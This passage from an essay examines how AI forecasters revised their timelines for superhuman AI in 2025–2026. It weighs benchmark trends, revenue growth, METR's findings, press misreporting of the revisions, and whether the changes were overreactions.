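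The mood was already changing when Wiblin's review came out, and in July he called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5.

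Epoch AI's capability index rose steadily throughout this period. Wiblin notes that GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was exactly on trend. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the index, AI was improving as fast in late 2025 as it ever had. He also saw no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as AI's inability to keep learning on the job. But steady progress can suddenly make AI much more useful, as happened when Opus 4.5 made few enough mistakes to finish whole projects.

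Benchmark scores don't measure whether people find AI useful, so a steady index of them doesn't prove that everyone should have kept their dates fixed. Some evidence from 2026 did reflect usefulness. By July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing for six months at a rate of 700% a year. The cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, although better chips were available. Anyone who had lengthened their timeline in 2025 because businesses found little use for AI had good reason to shorten it again.

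Those who had simply concluded from GPT-5 that progress was stalling had less excuse, because they could have checked the index at the time. When they changed their minds after Opus 4.5, they were correcting their own mistake, so their move from long timelines to short ones is weak evidence of how much AI progressed in those few months.

### How the press reported the revisions

News reports made some of these changes look larger than they were. After the AI Futures Project published its December 2025 model, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers measured Kokotajlo's delay from the year of the scenario instead of from his earlier median, which made it look about a year longer.

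The project's title made this mistake easy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at publication that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing the scenario would have been annoying. The post suggested thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

Even calling such a scenario the most likely one can be misleading. Suppose a writer builds a ten-step story by repeatedly asking what will probably happen next. Each step is most likely to take one month but could take much longer, and takes two months on average. The most likely lengths add up to ten months. But if the lengths are independent and follow a common kind of skewed distribution, the most likely total is 19 months, because a few steps will almost certainly run long.

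The summary of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, makes the opposite error about the November revision. It says the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had moved five months earlier. The article itself correctly explains that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's SAR date had moved by about a year and Lifland's by more than two, so someone who read only the summary would greatly underestimate the change.

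Headlines also tend to give only the early end of a forecast. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in a subtitle that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That would be true whether the experts gave it a 5% or a 60% chance. A useful report of a revision gives the old and new probabilities of reaching the same milestone by the same date.

### Were these overreactions?

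One reason to think forecasters overreacted in November is that they drew so much from one investigation. METR studied a single company, METR's estimate of the change in pace was as low as 1.1 under some assumptions, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence about the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of an SAR that year somewhat below 50%. He also questioned whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's chart.

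The April revisions also relied on a disputed measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the design of METR's time-horizon test can't support the conclusions people draw from it. Kokotajlo had written in December that relying on it so heavily made him "quite nervous". He considered it the best single source of evidence, but nobody knew whether the trend would stay exponential or what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

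The long swing in Kokotajlo's AGI median, from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back, is less convincing as evidence of overreaction. The outward move came mainly from repairs to a model and the return mainly from data, so the two don't show him reacting too strongly to the same kind of evidence. Medians also don't provide enough information for the movement test.

A better reason to think the 2026 revisions were sound is that Kokotajlo had said in advance what would change his mind. The evidence he listed in December 2025 included:

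| What he planned to watch | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether benchmark trends, especially time horizons, kept their pace | They did, though METR had to change its tasks |
| Better information about how much AI speeds up coding | Estimates rose, mostly from Anthropic's own staff |
| Whether AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, or only twofold | Nearly threefold growth in the six months to July, a pace of about eightfold a year |

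He had thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow down within a year or two. It hadn't, and the other two results also favoured shorter timelines. He had told readers he would move his date earlier in that case. He also wanted to know how much AI's performance improves when it has more time, which he thought could move his forecast in either direction. The three results aren't independent, since better coding agents would raise all of them, but together they are much stronger evidence than one impressive release.

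Some critics of short timelines have also changed their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, was later updated with the note "It looks like I was wrong!" Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's January forecast of the year's time horizon already looked too cautious by early March. She later decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although that result was more ambiguous on closer inspection.

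In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says a strong move towards shorter timelines is clearly justified if METR is right. The report showed that AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised, which meant less progress remained to be made, and that AI was improving faster. Either finding alone would bring the forecast date forward, but both came from the same investigation, so a mistake in it could affect both.

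Mowshowitz's other criticism is that many forecasters should have moved months earlier. He thought the METR report mostly confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their internal progress. Kokotajlo's April revision supports this criticism. In December he already knew that the time horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024, but he used 5.5 months, partly because he expected growth in reinforcement learning to slow. That was a reasonable prediction, but it meant discounting two years of faster progress before any sign of a slowdown. In the rough calculation above, going from 5.5 months to four accounts for 18 of the 25 months by which he shortened his timeline in April, so he could have made most of that revision in December, without waiting for another model.
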